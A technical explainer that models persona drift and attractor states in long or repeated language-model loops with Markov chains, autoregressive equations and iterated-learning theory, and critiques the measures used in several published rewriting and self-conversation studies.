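# Dynamical-systems models of persona drift and attractors in long language-model conversations

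## Treating a conversation as a dynamical system

A dynamical system is one whose current state, together with a fixed rule, determines its next state, or at least the probabilities of its possible next states. Mathematicians have long described planets, animal populations and financial markets this way. More recently, researchers have done the same for large language models, because each reply becomes part of the text from which the model produces the next one. Small tendencies can therefore accumulate over a long conversation and lead it somewhere that no single reply would have suggested.

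The best-known case comes from Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4, the safety report released with the model. Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 with almost no instructions. Within thirty turns, most conversations had moved from greetings to consciousness and mutual gratitude, and then to emoji and near-silence. Anthropic called this ending an "attractor state". Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that conversations between newer versions end differently, but the term is still in use.

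"Attractor" is a mathematical term, and using it commits a researcher to predictions about new conversations. Conversations with different openings should end alike, and one that is knocked off course should come back. If the theory is quantitative, it should also predict how many turns the return takes. Without such predictions, the term only restates that the observed conversations ended the same way.

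### States, rules and attractors

The *state* is whatever the analyst tracks from turn to turn. It may be the whole text so far or only a summary of it, such as a score from 0 to 1 for how warm the last reply sounded. The *update rule* maps the state at one turn to the state at the next. For a language model, the rule usually involves chance because the program draws each next word from a weighted list of candidates, so two runs from the same state soon diverge. A run's *trajectory* is the series of states it passes through.

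An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, that trajectories from many starting points approach and return to after a small disturbance. Its *basin* is the set of starting points that lead there. For example, a marble dropped into an egg tray rolls to the bottom of one of the hollows. The bottom of each hollow is an attractor, and the hollow is its basin. If the marble is nudged, it rolls back unless the nudge carries it over a ridge. According to *Hidden early-warning signals in scale-free networks*, when a system starts taking longer to return to a stable state, it is a sign that the state is becoming less stable.

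An attractor can be a single state or a *limit cycle*, in which several states recur in a fixed order. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a two-step cycle in models that paraphrase their own paraphrases (*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*).

When the rule includes chance, a trajectory never quite settles, but it can be described by the long-run share of time it spends in each state, called the *stationary distribution*. This is easiest to work out for a system with the *Markov property*, which means that once the present state is known, earlier states don't help predict the next one. Snakes and ladders has this property because only the current square affects the chances of where a player lands next. A system that has the Markov property and moves in steps is called a Markov chain.

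Much of this work is about *persona drift*, a measured change over turns in the character a model displays, away from either its default character or an assigned one. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines drift as progressive divergence from the assigned role, while Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, define it as gradual movement away from the personality that the provider specified. A model that moves from an assigned role back toward its default is therefore drifting under the first definition but not the second. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models with a sarcastic persona grew milder over 100 turns and models with a cold persona grew warmer, so they were leaving their roles and quite possibly returning to their defaults.

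### What goes into the next reply

Attractors are properties of the whole loop, including its software, not of the language model alone. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, therefore separates the generator (the language model) from the rule that builds its next input. The same generator can behave quite differently under a different rule. Most experiments use one of three set-ups.

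In a *transmission chain*, each model call receives the previous output but none of the earlier ones, as in the telephone game. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, write this as text(i+1) = LLM(task, text(i)). The first call receives a human text and an instruction such as "rephrase". Every later call receives the same instruction and the latest text, and the chain runs for 50 generations. Anything a rewrite omits is lost unless a later call happens to produce it again.

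In a self-conversation, each reply is added to the end of the transcript, and the next model call takes the whole transcript as input, so the opening turn is still part of the input at the end. Researchers call the conversation *self-play* when both speakers are instances of the same model and *mixed play* when they are different models. Ko and Geiping ran both, as 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics.

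A conversation with a user is a *driven system*, meaning that its state depends on outside messages as well as its own past. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks drift along a single direction in a model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it reads and writes). Coding conversations generally move little along this direction, while conversations about therapy and philosophy often drift. A user who keeps pushing can hold a conversation far from its default for as long as the pushing lasts, even if there is no attractor there.

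Ignoring these differences leads to mistakes. Kaplanski inserted foreign text into 30-step loops, run mainly on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, and counted how often a run ended in a different cluster of similar outputs from a matching run without the insertion. In loops where each output replaces the last, nearly every run switched. The inserted text had become the next state, so the switch was true by construction and is not evidence of extreme fragility. When the model saw the inserted text for one step and the loop did not store it, between 12% and 32% of runs switched.

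### Choosing what to track

The obvious candidate for the state is the full transcript. It is Markov almost by definition, since a model with fixed weights has no other input. But the transcript grows with every turn. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), which applies control theory to prompting, calls this behaviour "shift-and-grow" and contrasts it with the fixed-size state of classical systems. Because the transcript keeps getting longer, no state occurs twice in one run, so the system cannot settle into one.

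So an attractor in a growing conversation can exist only in a summary of it. Loops that discard their oldest text are an exception, because their state has a maximum length and could in principle recur. Ko and Geiping summarise each reply as an embedding, a list of 384 numbers chosen so that similar texts get similar lists. *SPASM* (2026) uses a single number. The experimenters asked a simulated persona the same questions before the conversation and again at set turns. The drift at turn t is the cosine distance between the embeddings of the early and later answers, which measures the angle between them.

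A single distance from baseline is a convenient measure of drift, but it leaves out direction. Two runs can both be 0.3 from their baseline and still be far apart, just as two towns can both be thirty miles from London. If drift levels off at 0.3 in every run, the runs may have settled in the same state or in many different ones.

Summaries also tend to lose the Markov property. Suppose the state is a warmth score, and two conversations both score 0.5. In one, a friendly user has been coaxing a cold persona upward for ten turns. In the other, a warm persona has just turned curt after an insult. The model receives very different transcripts and will probably reply differently. The previous score would help distinguish these cases, so a simple test is to check whether including it improves predictions of the next score on fresh conversations, compared with using the present score alone. If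 it does, the summary is not Markov, and a formula that assumes otherwise can give a badly wrong estimate of the speed of drift.

### The simplest model

Let x(t) be a score at turn t. The simplest useful update rule is

x(t+1) = c + φx(t) + noise

where c is a constant and the noise is a fresh random amount each turn, zero on average, with standard deviation σ. Statisticians know this as the first-order autoregressive model; *Early warning signals detect critical impacts of experimental warming* uses it, without the constant, for population counts. The number φ is the *retention factor*. Take it to lie between 0 and 1.

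Where does the score end up? Leave out the noise and look for a value μ that the rule does not change. Then μ = c + φμ, and so

μ = c/(1 − φ).

Subtract μ from both sides of the rule and it becomes x(t+1) − μ = φ(x(t) − μ) + noise. Each turn keeps a fraction φ of the deviation from the long-run level, and after t turns a fraction φ^t is left. The *half-life* is the number of turns in which a deviation shrinks by half. Setting φ^h = 0.5 gives

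h = ln 0.5 / ln φ.

With c = 0.1 and φ = 0.8, the long-run level is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. If a run starts at a very warm 0.9, its score on average falls to 0.82, 0.756 and 0.705 over the next three turns, and the gap to 0.5 halves every 3.1 turns. The average score is 0.543 by turn 10 and 0.505 by turn 20. A run that starts at 0.1 rises toward 0.5 at the same rate.

Noise stops any actual run from resting at 0.5. Each turn multiplies the existing variance V by φ² and adds σ² of its own. The two effects balance when V = φ²V + σ², which makes the long-run standard deviation

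σ/√(1 − φ²).

With σ = 0.06 and φ = 0.8, the spread is 0.1. Raising φ to 0.95 with the same noise increases the spread to 0.19 and gives a half-life of 13.5 turns. Scores that return more slowly also vary more widely, and *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* relies on that link when it treats rising variance as a warning of abrupt change. Slow return can also make short experiments misleading. After 20 turns at φ = 0.95, 36% of the initial deviation remains, so it would be wrong to take the last score as the value the conversation settles at.

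A linear rule is a reasonable model of a conversation near an attractor, because almost any smooth rule is approximately linear there. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of financial meltdowns, derives the continuous-time version of the equation this way. Deviations from a stable equilibrium fade at a rate α, which corresponds to φ = e^(−α) per turn, and the long-run variance is σ²/2α. But because nearly every smooth system follows the equation close to its resting point, a good fit there is no evidence for any particular mechanism. With φ between 0 and 1, the equation also has only one resting point, so fitting it cannot reveal a second basin or a limit cycle.

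The model does make predictions that can turn out wrong. Fitting c and φ to the early turns of some conversations gives a level and a half-life that can be tested on later turns and on other conversations. When φ is large, the predicted level is sensitive to small changes in φ. For example, with c held at 0.1, raising φ from 0.8 to 0.85 raises the level from 0.5 to 0.67. A curve fitted to completed conversations is weaker evidence for the model because it isn't tested on new data.

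### Pull, lock-in and plain noise

A score that moves for a while and then stays roughly level has sometimes, but not always, been pulled to that level. *Pull* is movement toward the same value from any starting point, as in the worked example, where runs that start at 0.9 and 0.1 both approach 0.5.

*Lock-in* is settling into whichever pattern happened to appear early, so that different runs end in different places. For example, suppose a bag holds one red ball and one blue ball. A ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour, and this is repeated many times. The share of red fluctuates at first and then settles, perhaps near 0.2 in one bag and near 0.9 in another. Across many bags, the final share is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, but someone who watched only one bag would think its final share had been fixed from the start. Conversations might lock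 in similarly through *carryover*, the raised chance that a behaviour shown at one turn appears again at the next. However, the carryover has to build up with repetition. If only the latest turn counts, the effect of an early accident fades like that of any other deviation.

When φ = 0, the scores are noise around a constant mean. Every reply scores about 0.5, regardless of the reply before it. This can look like settling when the starting text comes from someone else. If a hostile human text scores 0.9 and everything the model writes scores about 0.5, the plot drops from 0.9 to 0.5 and stays there, but the whole drop happens in one step and a single call would have revealed it. Perez and colleagues guard against this by comparing the scores after the first generation with later scores. Averaging can also make noise look like settling, because the running mean of pure noise steadies as readings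 accumulate. A summary of a long stretch of transcript has some averaging built in. Kaplanski's main measure covers roughly the last six or seven steps, so part of its smoothness comes from the measure itself.

No single run can settle which process is at work. Varied starting points, repeated runs and deliberate disturbances can.

| | Different starting points | Repeated runs from one start | Disturbance late in a run |
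|---|---|---|---|
| Pull | Gap shrinks turn by turn | Runs end in the same region | Fades over several turns, toward the common level |
| Lock-in | Runs end in different places | Runs end in different places | No return to a common level |
| Noise around a constant mean | Gap closes in one turn | Runs stay in the same region throughout | Gone at the next turn |

The table is harder to apply to a system with several basins. Runs that start in different basins end in different states, even though repeated runs from a point deep inside one basin end in the same state.

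Perez and colleagues started chains from 20 human texts with a wide range of scores, ran each chain with five random seeds, and fitted the line final score = I + s × initial score. A slope s near zero means the final score barely depends on the initial one. Under the linear model, the slope after n steps is φ^n and the intercept is μ(1 − φ^n), so I/(1 − s) recovers the level μ. The fit can't reliably recover the speed of convergence, because after 50 steps a retention factor φ of 0.8 leaves a slope of about 0.00001, which is too small to distinguish from zero in any experiment. Distinguishing pull toward μ from plain noise requires data from the intermediate turns.

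In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, the sarcastic and cold personas also seem to start from different points and converge on a default. (The paper's subtitle uses the word "lock-in", but such convergence would be pull.) The test is incomplete because the study measured the sarcastic persona's drift on harm, negative emotion and inappropriate communication, but the cold persona's on empathy and anthropomorphism. The results therefore do not show any one score converging on the default from both sides.

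Ko and Geiping ran language models in self-play and repeated selected settings over three seeds each. The trajectories start in a shared region and gradually separate by model, which is hard to reconcile with noise around a constant mean. Repeated runs of the same setting ended in comparable regions. This counts against lock-in, though three seeds are limited evidence.

Ko and Geiping's separation score is weaker evidence for separate regions than they suggest. The score is the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour, divided by the model's own spread, and they take values above one as a sign of separate regions. But that average squared distance equals the sum of the two models' spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. The score therefore cannot fall below one, and two models with identical endpoint distributions would score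 2. The reported values run from 1.50 to 4.08, and four of the eight are under 2. The evidence for separate regions has to come from the plotted trajectories and other endpoint measures.

Kaplanski compared pairs of undisturbed runs that started from the same prompt, in a loop that appends each output to the transcript. The two runs ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. This could be lock-in, or it could be chance, because an analyst drew the cluster boundaries and a run that hovers near one may finish on either side. Checking whether the runs stay apart once they have separated would help to decide between these explanations.

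Kaplanski inserted up to 400 tokens (roughly 300 words) into loops that kept only the last 12,000 characters. Even with 400 tokens inserted, only about 36% of runs left their original cluster and were still outside it at the end. In loops that kept everything, that share passed half at around 400 tokens and reached 75–80% by 1,500. The short-memory loops appear more stable partly because the software deletes the inserted text from their window within 10 to 15 steps. A recovery rate measured in one loop therefore may not hold in another that keeps more of its past.

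## What Markov chain and iterated learning theory predict

Researchers can fit a level and a retention factor to finished conversations, but a theory is more useful if it predicts both numbers beforehand. General Markov chain theory covers everything a language model writes but predicts very little about conversations of ordinary length. Iterated learning theory covers fewer cases and makes much sharper predictions.

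### The Markov chain of a language model

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) treats any model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time as a Markov chain. The state is the model's current input, a string of at most K tokens, where K is the size of the context window. Each new token joins the end of the string, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out.

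Suppose there are only two tokens, 0 and 1, and K = 3. The chain then has 14 states: two strings of one token, four of two and eight of three. From 0 it can move to 00 or 01, and from 011 it can move to 110 or 111. The six shorter strings are *transient*, which means the chain never returns to them after leaving, because strings never get shorter. The eight full-length strings form a *recurrent class*, which means the chain never leaves this set and can get from any string in it to any other. It can do so in three steps, because the model gives every token a nonzero probability and can therefore write any three tokens in a row.

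The same argument works for any vocabulary of T tokens and any K. The chain has one recurrent class, which contains all the full-length strings, so it has one stationary distribution. The share of time the chain spends in each string tends to a long-run value that doesn't depend on the prompt. The chain has T + T² + … + T^K states, which is about 10^9628 for GPT-3, with its 50,257 tokens and window of 2,048.

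How fast does the chain get there? Let ε be the smallest probability, over all pairs of full-length strings, of going from one to the other in exactly K steps. After n steps, where n is at least K, the probability of being in any given state differs from its long-run value by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1).

Here ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of complete windows of tokens written so far. The bound is multiplied by 1 − 2ε once per window, so it shrinks more slowly when the window is longer or ε is smaller. Temperature, which controls how evenly the program draws among candidate tokens, affects the bound by changing ε.

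Zekri and colleagues illustrated this by training a tiny model on a sequence of 40 binary digits in which the sum of the previous three digits determined the next one. The chain reached its stationary distribution in 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and in 300 steps at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.2, it still had not reached that distribution after a million steps.

The training rule may explain this. If the next digit is 0 after an even sum and 1 after an odd one, a model that followed the rule exactly would split the eight full-length strings into four closed loops: 000 and 111 each repeat forever, 010 and 101 alternate, and the other four strings follow one another in a ring. A run can move to another loop only if the model writes an improbable digit, which it hardly ever does at a low temperature. The stationary distribution is still unique, but a run of any practical length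 will probably stay in the loop it started in.

### Conversations shorter than the window

The bound is useless for a real model. The probabilities of reaching GPT-3's 10^9628 or so full-length strings must sum to 1, so the smallest, ε, cannot exceed about 10^−9628. With ε that small, halving the bound takes more than 10^9630 tokens. Zekri and colleagues also plot the bound for three real language models, apparently with ε set to 10^−6, which is far larger than any real vocabulary and window allow. Convergence may well be much faster than the bound, but we can't tell from the theorem by how much.

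Most conversations end long before they fill the context window. A hundred replies of 200 tokens each total 20,000 tokens, a tenth of a 200,000-token window. Every state such a conversation visits is transient, so the theorem predicts only that the string will get longer. The opening message is also still part of the input when the conversation ends.

Even when the context window is full, it could contain any text, because the recurrent class includes every possible string of K tokens, including courteous ones, hostile ones and gibberish. A single recurrent class therefore does not imply a single attractor.

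A chain with two states, A and B, shows the difference. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) solves this case exactly. If the chain moves from A to B with probability a and from B to A with probability b, its long-run share of time in A is b/(a + b). Each step multiplies any deviation from that share by 1 − a − b, which corresponds to φ. If a and b are both one in a million, the stationary distribution is unique, with half the time in each state. But the half-life of a deviation is about 347,000 steps, so almost every run of 100 steps ends in the state where it began. A researcher watching those runs would report two attractors, which would be correct for practical purposes.

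The guarantee also depends on every token having some chance of being next. Many chat systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling the next token, so they may be unable to produce some strings.

Zekri and colleagues expect the stationary distribution to reflect how often strings occurred in training. Their tiny model fits this, since it spent almost equal time in each string from its training data. Nobody can check this directly for a model with 10^9628 states.

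In a transmission chain, each output replaces the last, so the process is Markov from the first call and avoids the problem with the context window. But predicting where the chain goes still requires an account of how each output depends on the previous one.

### Learners who learn from learners

Researchers first used iterated learning to study how languages change. A learner hears some utterances, works out which language probably produced them, and then speaks. The next learner hears only what that learner said and does the same.

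Griffiths and Kalish assume that the learners are Bayesian. Before hearing anything, a learner gives each hypothesis h a probability P(h), called the *prior*. After observing data d, the learner updates this to the *posterior*

P(h|d) = P(d|h)P(h)/P(d),

where P(d|h) is the probability of the data if h is true. The learner then draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

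Where does this lead? Suppose that at some step the learners' hypotheses follow the prior. The data they produce then have the distribution P(d) = Σ P(d|h)P(h), summing over hypotheses. The chance that the next learner adopts a particular h, summing over possible data, is

Σ P(h|d)P(d) = Σ P(d|h)P(h) = P(h).

The first equality is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible data under h add up to 1. A step of the chain therefore leaves the prior unchanged, which makes the prior a stationary distribution. If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, and the chain does not cycle with a fixed period, it converges to the prior from any start. Intuitively, the opening data enter the chain only once, whereas the prior affects every step.

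Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling, a way to draw random values from a complicated distribution. Under standard results for Gibbs sampling, the distance to the prior shrinks geometrically, as deviations do in the linear model.

The proof holds only if all learners share one prior, are right about how hypotheses generate data, and draw hypotheses from the posterior rather than pick the most probable one. The last condition matters more than one might expect.

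Suppose two languages each have a single word and agree on half of all objects. Each learner sees one object and whether the previous speaker used the word for it, and speakers make mistakes 5% of the time. The prior favours the first language by 60 to 40. By Griffiths and Kalish's formulas, learners who draw from the posterior end up speaking the first language 60% of the time. Learners who always choose the more probable language end up speaking it about 95% of the time, and would do so even if its prior were 51% or 90%. For these learners, the final share depends on the error rate and how much the languages overlap, so it would be a badly misleading estimate of the prior.

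### The Gaussian case

*A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction* (Xu and Griffiths, 2010) applies the same reasoning to chains of people who each copy from memory what the previous person produced. When people copy a single quantity, such as the width of a drawn fish, the theory gives the linear model from the previous section and specifies its constants.

Suppose people believe that true widths m follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ0 and variance σ0². What they see is a noisy reading x, normally distributed around m with variance σx². Bayes' rule weights each source of information by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The posterior mean is therefore

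(x/σx² + μ0/σ0²) / (1/σx² + 1/σ0²).

Multiplying top and bottom by σ0²σx² and dividing through turns this into φx + (1 − φ)μ0, with

φ = σ0²/(σ0² + σx²).

The posterior variance is φσx². A person who draws a width from this posterior, and then reproduces it with the same noise σx², gives the next person

x(t+1) = (1 − φ)μ0 + φx(t) + noise,

where the noise has variance σx²(1 + φ). The constant c is (1 − φ)μ0, so the long-run level c/(1 − φ) is simply μ0, the prior mean. Dividing the noise variance by 1 − φ² gives a long-run variance of σ0² + σx².

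With σ0 = 1 and σx = 0.5, φ = 1/1.25 = 0.8, and the half-life is 3.1 reproductions. Xu and Griffiths simulated chains with these values that started from 20. If the prior mean is 0, the average falls to 16, then 12.8, then 10.2, and is about 2.1 after ten reproductions. Worse perception speeds up convergence because people rely more on the prior when what they see is less reliable. Doubling σx to 1, for example, lowers φ to 0.5.

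The theory predicts both where the chain will converge and how fast. An experimenter could estimate σ0 and σx by measuring people's expectations and their perceptual noise separately, then compute φ before running the chain.

How people choose a hypothesis also matters less here than in the two-language example. If they store the most probable width instead of drawing one at random, but still reproduce it with noise, φ and the level stay the same and only the spread changes. In the example, the long-run variance drops from 1.25 to 0.69. So the long-run distribution of a chain like this can match the prior's centre but not its width.

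Xu and Griffiths tested the theory on students. They trained two groups on fish with mean widths of 3.66 cm and 4.72 cm, then ran 120 chains through 18 students in each group. The first students' reproductions averaged about 4.2 cm in both groups, and the last students' averaged 3.20 cm and 3.68 cm. The group trained on wider fish ended with wider reproductions, as the theory predicted, but both groups ended well below their training means.

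In a further experiment, students with no training settled at 3.54 cm. Xu and Griffiths therefore suggest that the trained students' prior was a compromise between the training and a general expectation that fish are narrower. This explanation fits the group trained on 4.72 cm, which settled between the two values at 3.68 cm, but not the group trained on 3.66 cm, which settled at 3.20 cm, below both 3.54 and 3.66. When individual students copied their own earlier reproductions, those trained on 3.66 cm also settled below both values, at 3.32 cm.

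The results supported the form of the rule more strongly. Each width was close to a linear function of the one before, and also knowing the width before that barely improved the prediction. But Xu and Griffiths estimated the link between successive widths from the chains instead of computing φ from separate measurements, so they did not test the predicted rate.

### What changes when the transcript grows

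Everything so far assumes that each learner sees only the latest output. In a self-conversation, the transcript keeps every earlier reply. How would the same Bayesian learner behave if it saw them all?

With the same σ0 = 1, σx = 0.5, prior mean of 0 and starting value of 20, the first reply again averages 16. The learner now bases the second reply on both the original 20 and the first reply, treating both as evidence about the same underlying quantity. The first reply matches what the learner already expected on average, so on average it does not shift the learner's estimate, and the second and all later replies also average 16. Within each run, the replies come to fluctuate around a value specific to that run, and these values scatter around 16 with a standard deviation of about 0.45.

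In a transmission chain, this learner returns to the prior mean with a half-life of 3.1 steps. With the same prior and noise but a growing transcript, it moves a fifth of the way there in one step and then stops, which is lock-in. The theory therefore predicts convergence to the prior for loops that discard old text, and it would be a mistake to apply that prediction to long conversations.

### Reading off a language model's priors

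If a chain of Bayesian learners ends at the prior, an experimenter can run the chain to measure the prior. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) did this with GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. "In-context" means the model learns only from the prompt, and its weights never change.

In one task they told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then used a program to pick a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked again with that age. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task, at a temperature of 1. They estimated that the lifespan chains settled after two rounds and the film-earnings chains after eleven.

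The resulting distributions looked much like those from earlier experiments with people. For six everyday quantities, including lifespans and the baking times of cakes, the most common values matched. But GPT-4's answers for the reigns of pharaohs were more realistic than those of people, who tend to overestimate them. Zhu and Griffiths made these comparisons by eye because they had the human results only as published graphs.

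Zhu and Griffiths ran a harder test, checking whether the recovered prior predicts GPT-4's answers to new questions about how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off. For proteins that switch genes on, predictions from the recovered prior had a typical error of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.21 for a flat prior, which treats every strength as equally likely. For proteins that switch genes off, the recovered prior did slightly worse than the flat prior, at 0.27 against 0.26, though its predictions correlated better with GPT-4's answers. The recovered prior contains some information, but it improves only a little on the flat prior.

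In another experiment, GPT-4 was given the results of ten coin tosses and had to predict the number of heads in another hundred. A program used that prediction to simulate ten new tosses for GPT-4, and the cycle repeated. The chains drifted towards 0% or 100% heads. On the Bayesian reading, GPT-4's prior is that most coins are almost completely biased, which would be a strange prior to have learned.

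Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose the model has no prior and just scales up the count it is given, so that seven heads in ten tosses become seventy in a hundred. The next ten tosses might give six heads or eight, and the model scales up that count in turn. The average number of heads across chains never changes, so nothing pulls a chain back to the middle. Each chain eventually reaches zero or ten heads and stays there. Of the chains that start at three heads, 70% end at zero and 30% at ten.

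This explanation also predicts how fast the distribution should change. If p is the current share of heads, each round of ten tosses multiplies the average value of p(1 − p) by 0.9. After twelve rounds, about 28% of the original value is left, and the distribution is already strongly U-shaped. Zhu and Griffiths estimate that their coin chains converged after a single round, even though they describe the U-shape as emerging gradually. The statistical test they report for the protein chains mainly detects a shift up or down. If they also used it for the coin chains, it could easily have missed a distribution spreading evenly in both directions.

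Varying the starting point can distinguish the two explanations, because a chain that converges to a prior should end with the same distribution from any start, unlike one that merely scales up. Cui and Yu varied the start for six models, not including GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini's results depended on the starting value, as the scaling explanation predicts. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled around 50% heads from every start, and Llama 3.1 70B settled towards the low end.

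GPT-4o's chains all ended near 100% heads, so it passes the test for having a prior. But Cui and Yu traced this result to GPT-4o's tendency to avoid predicting zero heads. That leaves all heads as the only state a chain can't leave, and every chain eventually reaches it. A small bias at one extreme of the state space can therefore determine where the whole process ends, even if the model doesn't believe that coins tend to land heads.

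For life expectancy, by contrast, all six models converged to similar distributions from every starting point. Of the two tasks that later work repeated, the results support the method for one and cast doubt on it for the other. Even where chains converge, the starting-point test cannot show that the model is drawing from a posterior, because in the Gaussian case a model that always stores the most probable value also reaches the prior mean from any start.

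Perez and colleagues object to the term "prior" because language models may not have priors in the sense that humans do. They define an attractor as the resting point of a repeated process, which avoids assuming a prior. Their objection is strongest when the only evidence for a prior is where the chain stopped, because saying that the chain converged to its prior then only restates where it stopped.

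Giving up priors altogether also means giving up the formula for φ. An experimenter can still make the forecast by starting the process from a wide range of values, running it for one round from each, and plotting the outputs against the inputs. If the points lie near a straight line, its slope is φ, and the long-run level is the value that comes out unchanged. Both numbers could then be tested against chains run afterwards, whether or not the model contains anything like a prior. Zhu and Griffiths instead took the long-run level and the number of rounds needed to reach it from the same chains.

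## Repeated rewriting and where the text settles

Rewriting loops are a good test for such forecasts because each output can serve as the next input and nothing else enters the loop. Perez and colleagues ran 1,800 chains, 100 for each combination of six models and three instructions. The models, from 2023 and 2024, were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3 in two sizes, and Mistral's Mistral-7B and Mixtral.

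The instructions differ in how much of the text the model has to keep. With "Rephrase", it has to keep the meaning but change the wording. With "Take inspiration", it writes an original text inspired by the old one. With "Continue", only the continuation goes to the next call, so the original soon drops out.

One starting text was an angry online comment in which a Vietnam veteran told a critic he was no friend and called him an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After GPT-3.5 rephrased it 50 times, the writer was still ending the friendship, but in a formal, impersonal tone. When asked instead to take inspiration from the text, the model arrived after 50 rounds at a paragraph about the joy of authentic relationships, and when asked to continue it, at a eulogy for a much-loved friend.

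### What moves and what stays put

Perez and colleagues scored every text on four properties. Toxicity is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the text is rude or disrespectful. Positivity is a score from −1 to 1 based on a list of words rated for sentiment. Difficulty is roughly the number of years of schooling a reader needs, and length is the number of characters. The starting texts were scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments.

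Toxicity fell quickly to almost zero. Positivity stayed close to its original distribution under "rephrase" but settled at more positive values under the other two instructions. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama made texts shorter on average, while Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini made them longer.

For most combinations of model, instruction and property, the distribution of scores kept moving away from where it was after the first rewrite, which is evidence against plain noise around a constant mean. This happened less often under "rephrase". Scores after a single rewrite can even put models in the wrong order. For one starting text under "take inspiration", Mistral-7B's texts looked less toxic than the smaller Llama's after one rewrite, but after nine rewrites the Llama's texts were much less toxic.

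### Why strength is not speed

Perez and colleagues fit a line with intercept I and slope s to initial and final scores, then use it to derive an attractor's *position*, I/(1 − s), and its *strength*, 1 − s. A strength of 0 means differences between the starting texts survive in full, and 1 means they have vanished.

Under the linear model, s = φ^n, so strength depends on the length of the chain as well as the speed of convergence. Perez and colleagues, however, treat strength as speed when they write of quicker convergence.

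| φ per rewrite | Half-life in rewrites | Strength after 10 | Strength after 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 0.893 | 1.000 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 0.651 | 0.995 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 0.401 | 0.923 |
| 0.98 | 34.3 | 0.183 | 0.636 |
| 0.99 | 69.0 | 0.096 | 0.395 |

After 50 rewrites, a chain that loses half its deviation at every step and one that loses only a tenth both have strengths above 0.99. Strength still ranks chains of equal length correctly, since a lower φ always gives a higher strength, but the size of a difference in strength is not meaningful. A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the half-life from 38 rewrites to 15, while an equal rise from 0.69 to 0.99 cuts it from 30 to 7.5.

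The rankings are fairly clear. Perez and colleagues estimate that attraction is stronger for "continue" than for "rephrase" by 0.22 to 0.42, with "take inspiration" in between. It is stronger for toxicity than for length by 0.24 to 0.47. GPT-4o-mini and the larger Llama show weaker attraction than GPT-3.5, Mixtral and the smaller Llama.

In principle, we can recover φ from a published strength s after n steps, using φ = s^(1/n). If s is 0.36 after 50 steps, give or take 0.05, then φ lies between about 0.977 and 0.982. But if s is 0.005 after 50 steps, with the same margin, φ could be anything from 0 to 0.94.

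A better method is to fit a separate slope at each generation and plot its logarithm against the generation number. Under the linear model the points fall on a straight line with gradient ln φ, so if they curve, the model is wrong. The first rewrite may differ from later ones because its input is human writing, and errors in scoring the initial texts make every slope smaller. Both effects shift the whole line up or down without changing its gradient.

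### When the line misleads

All 72 combinations of model, instruction and property gave a slope between −1 and 1, so every one of them has an attractor by Perez and colleagues' definition. But random errors in the scoring tool could be enough to meet that definition. Even if rewriting preserved every text's true score, these errors would bring the slope below 1 and place the attractor at the average score of the texts the experimenters had chosen. Comparing slopes at successive generations would reveal this, because the slopes would not shrink.

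A linear fit also cannot reveal a second basin, and the final positivity scores in both Llama models had two peaks. For example, if starting scores are spread evenly from −1 to 1, chains finish at either −0.9 or 0.9, and 80% of them finish on the same side of 0 as they began, the fitted slope is 0.81 and the intercept is 0. The method would then give a weak attractor at 0, where no chain finishes.

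The reported comparisons of attractor position are almost uninformative for difficulty and length. Perez and colleagues gave each model's and each task's effect a standard normal prior, which implies a 95% range of about ±2.8 for the difference between two effects before any data are seen. After fitting, the ranges are almost exactly as wide. That prior suits positivity, which runs from −1 to 1, but it is far too narrow for difficulty, measured in years of schooling, and length, measured in characters. Judging by the plots, the models may well differ in the length at which their texts settle.

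The best evidence that an attractor's position is more than a redescription of the data comes from a forecast. Perez and colleagues estimated each attractor from the first ten generations and compared it with the scores at generation 50. By eye, the distributions had moved toward the predicted positions. The researchers could also have tested the rate. Under the linear model, the slope after 50 generations equals the ten-generation slope raised to the fifth power, so a strength of 0.65 after ten generations should become 0.99 after 50.

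Chains in which two models take turns offer another test. Suppose the first model alone would settle at μ1 with retention factor φ1, and the second at μ2 with φ2. Just after the second model's turn, the mixed chain settles at

[(1 − φ2)μ2 + φ2(1 − φ1)μ1] / (1 − φ1φ2).

The two weights add to 1, so this is an average of μ1 and μ2 and must lie between them. When Perez and colleagues alternated Mistral-7B with the smaller Llama, the position was often, but not always, between the two. Either the estimates are too noisy, or one model reacts to something in the other's writing that the score doesn't measure.

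### How much the instruction lets go

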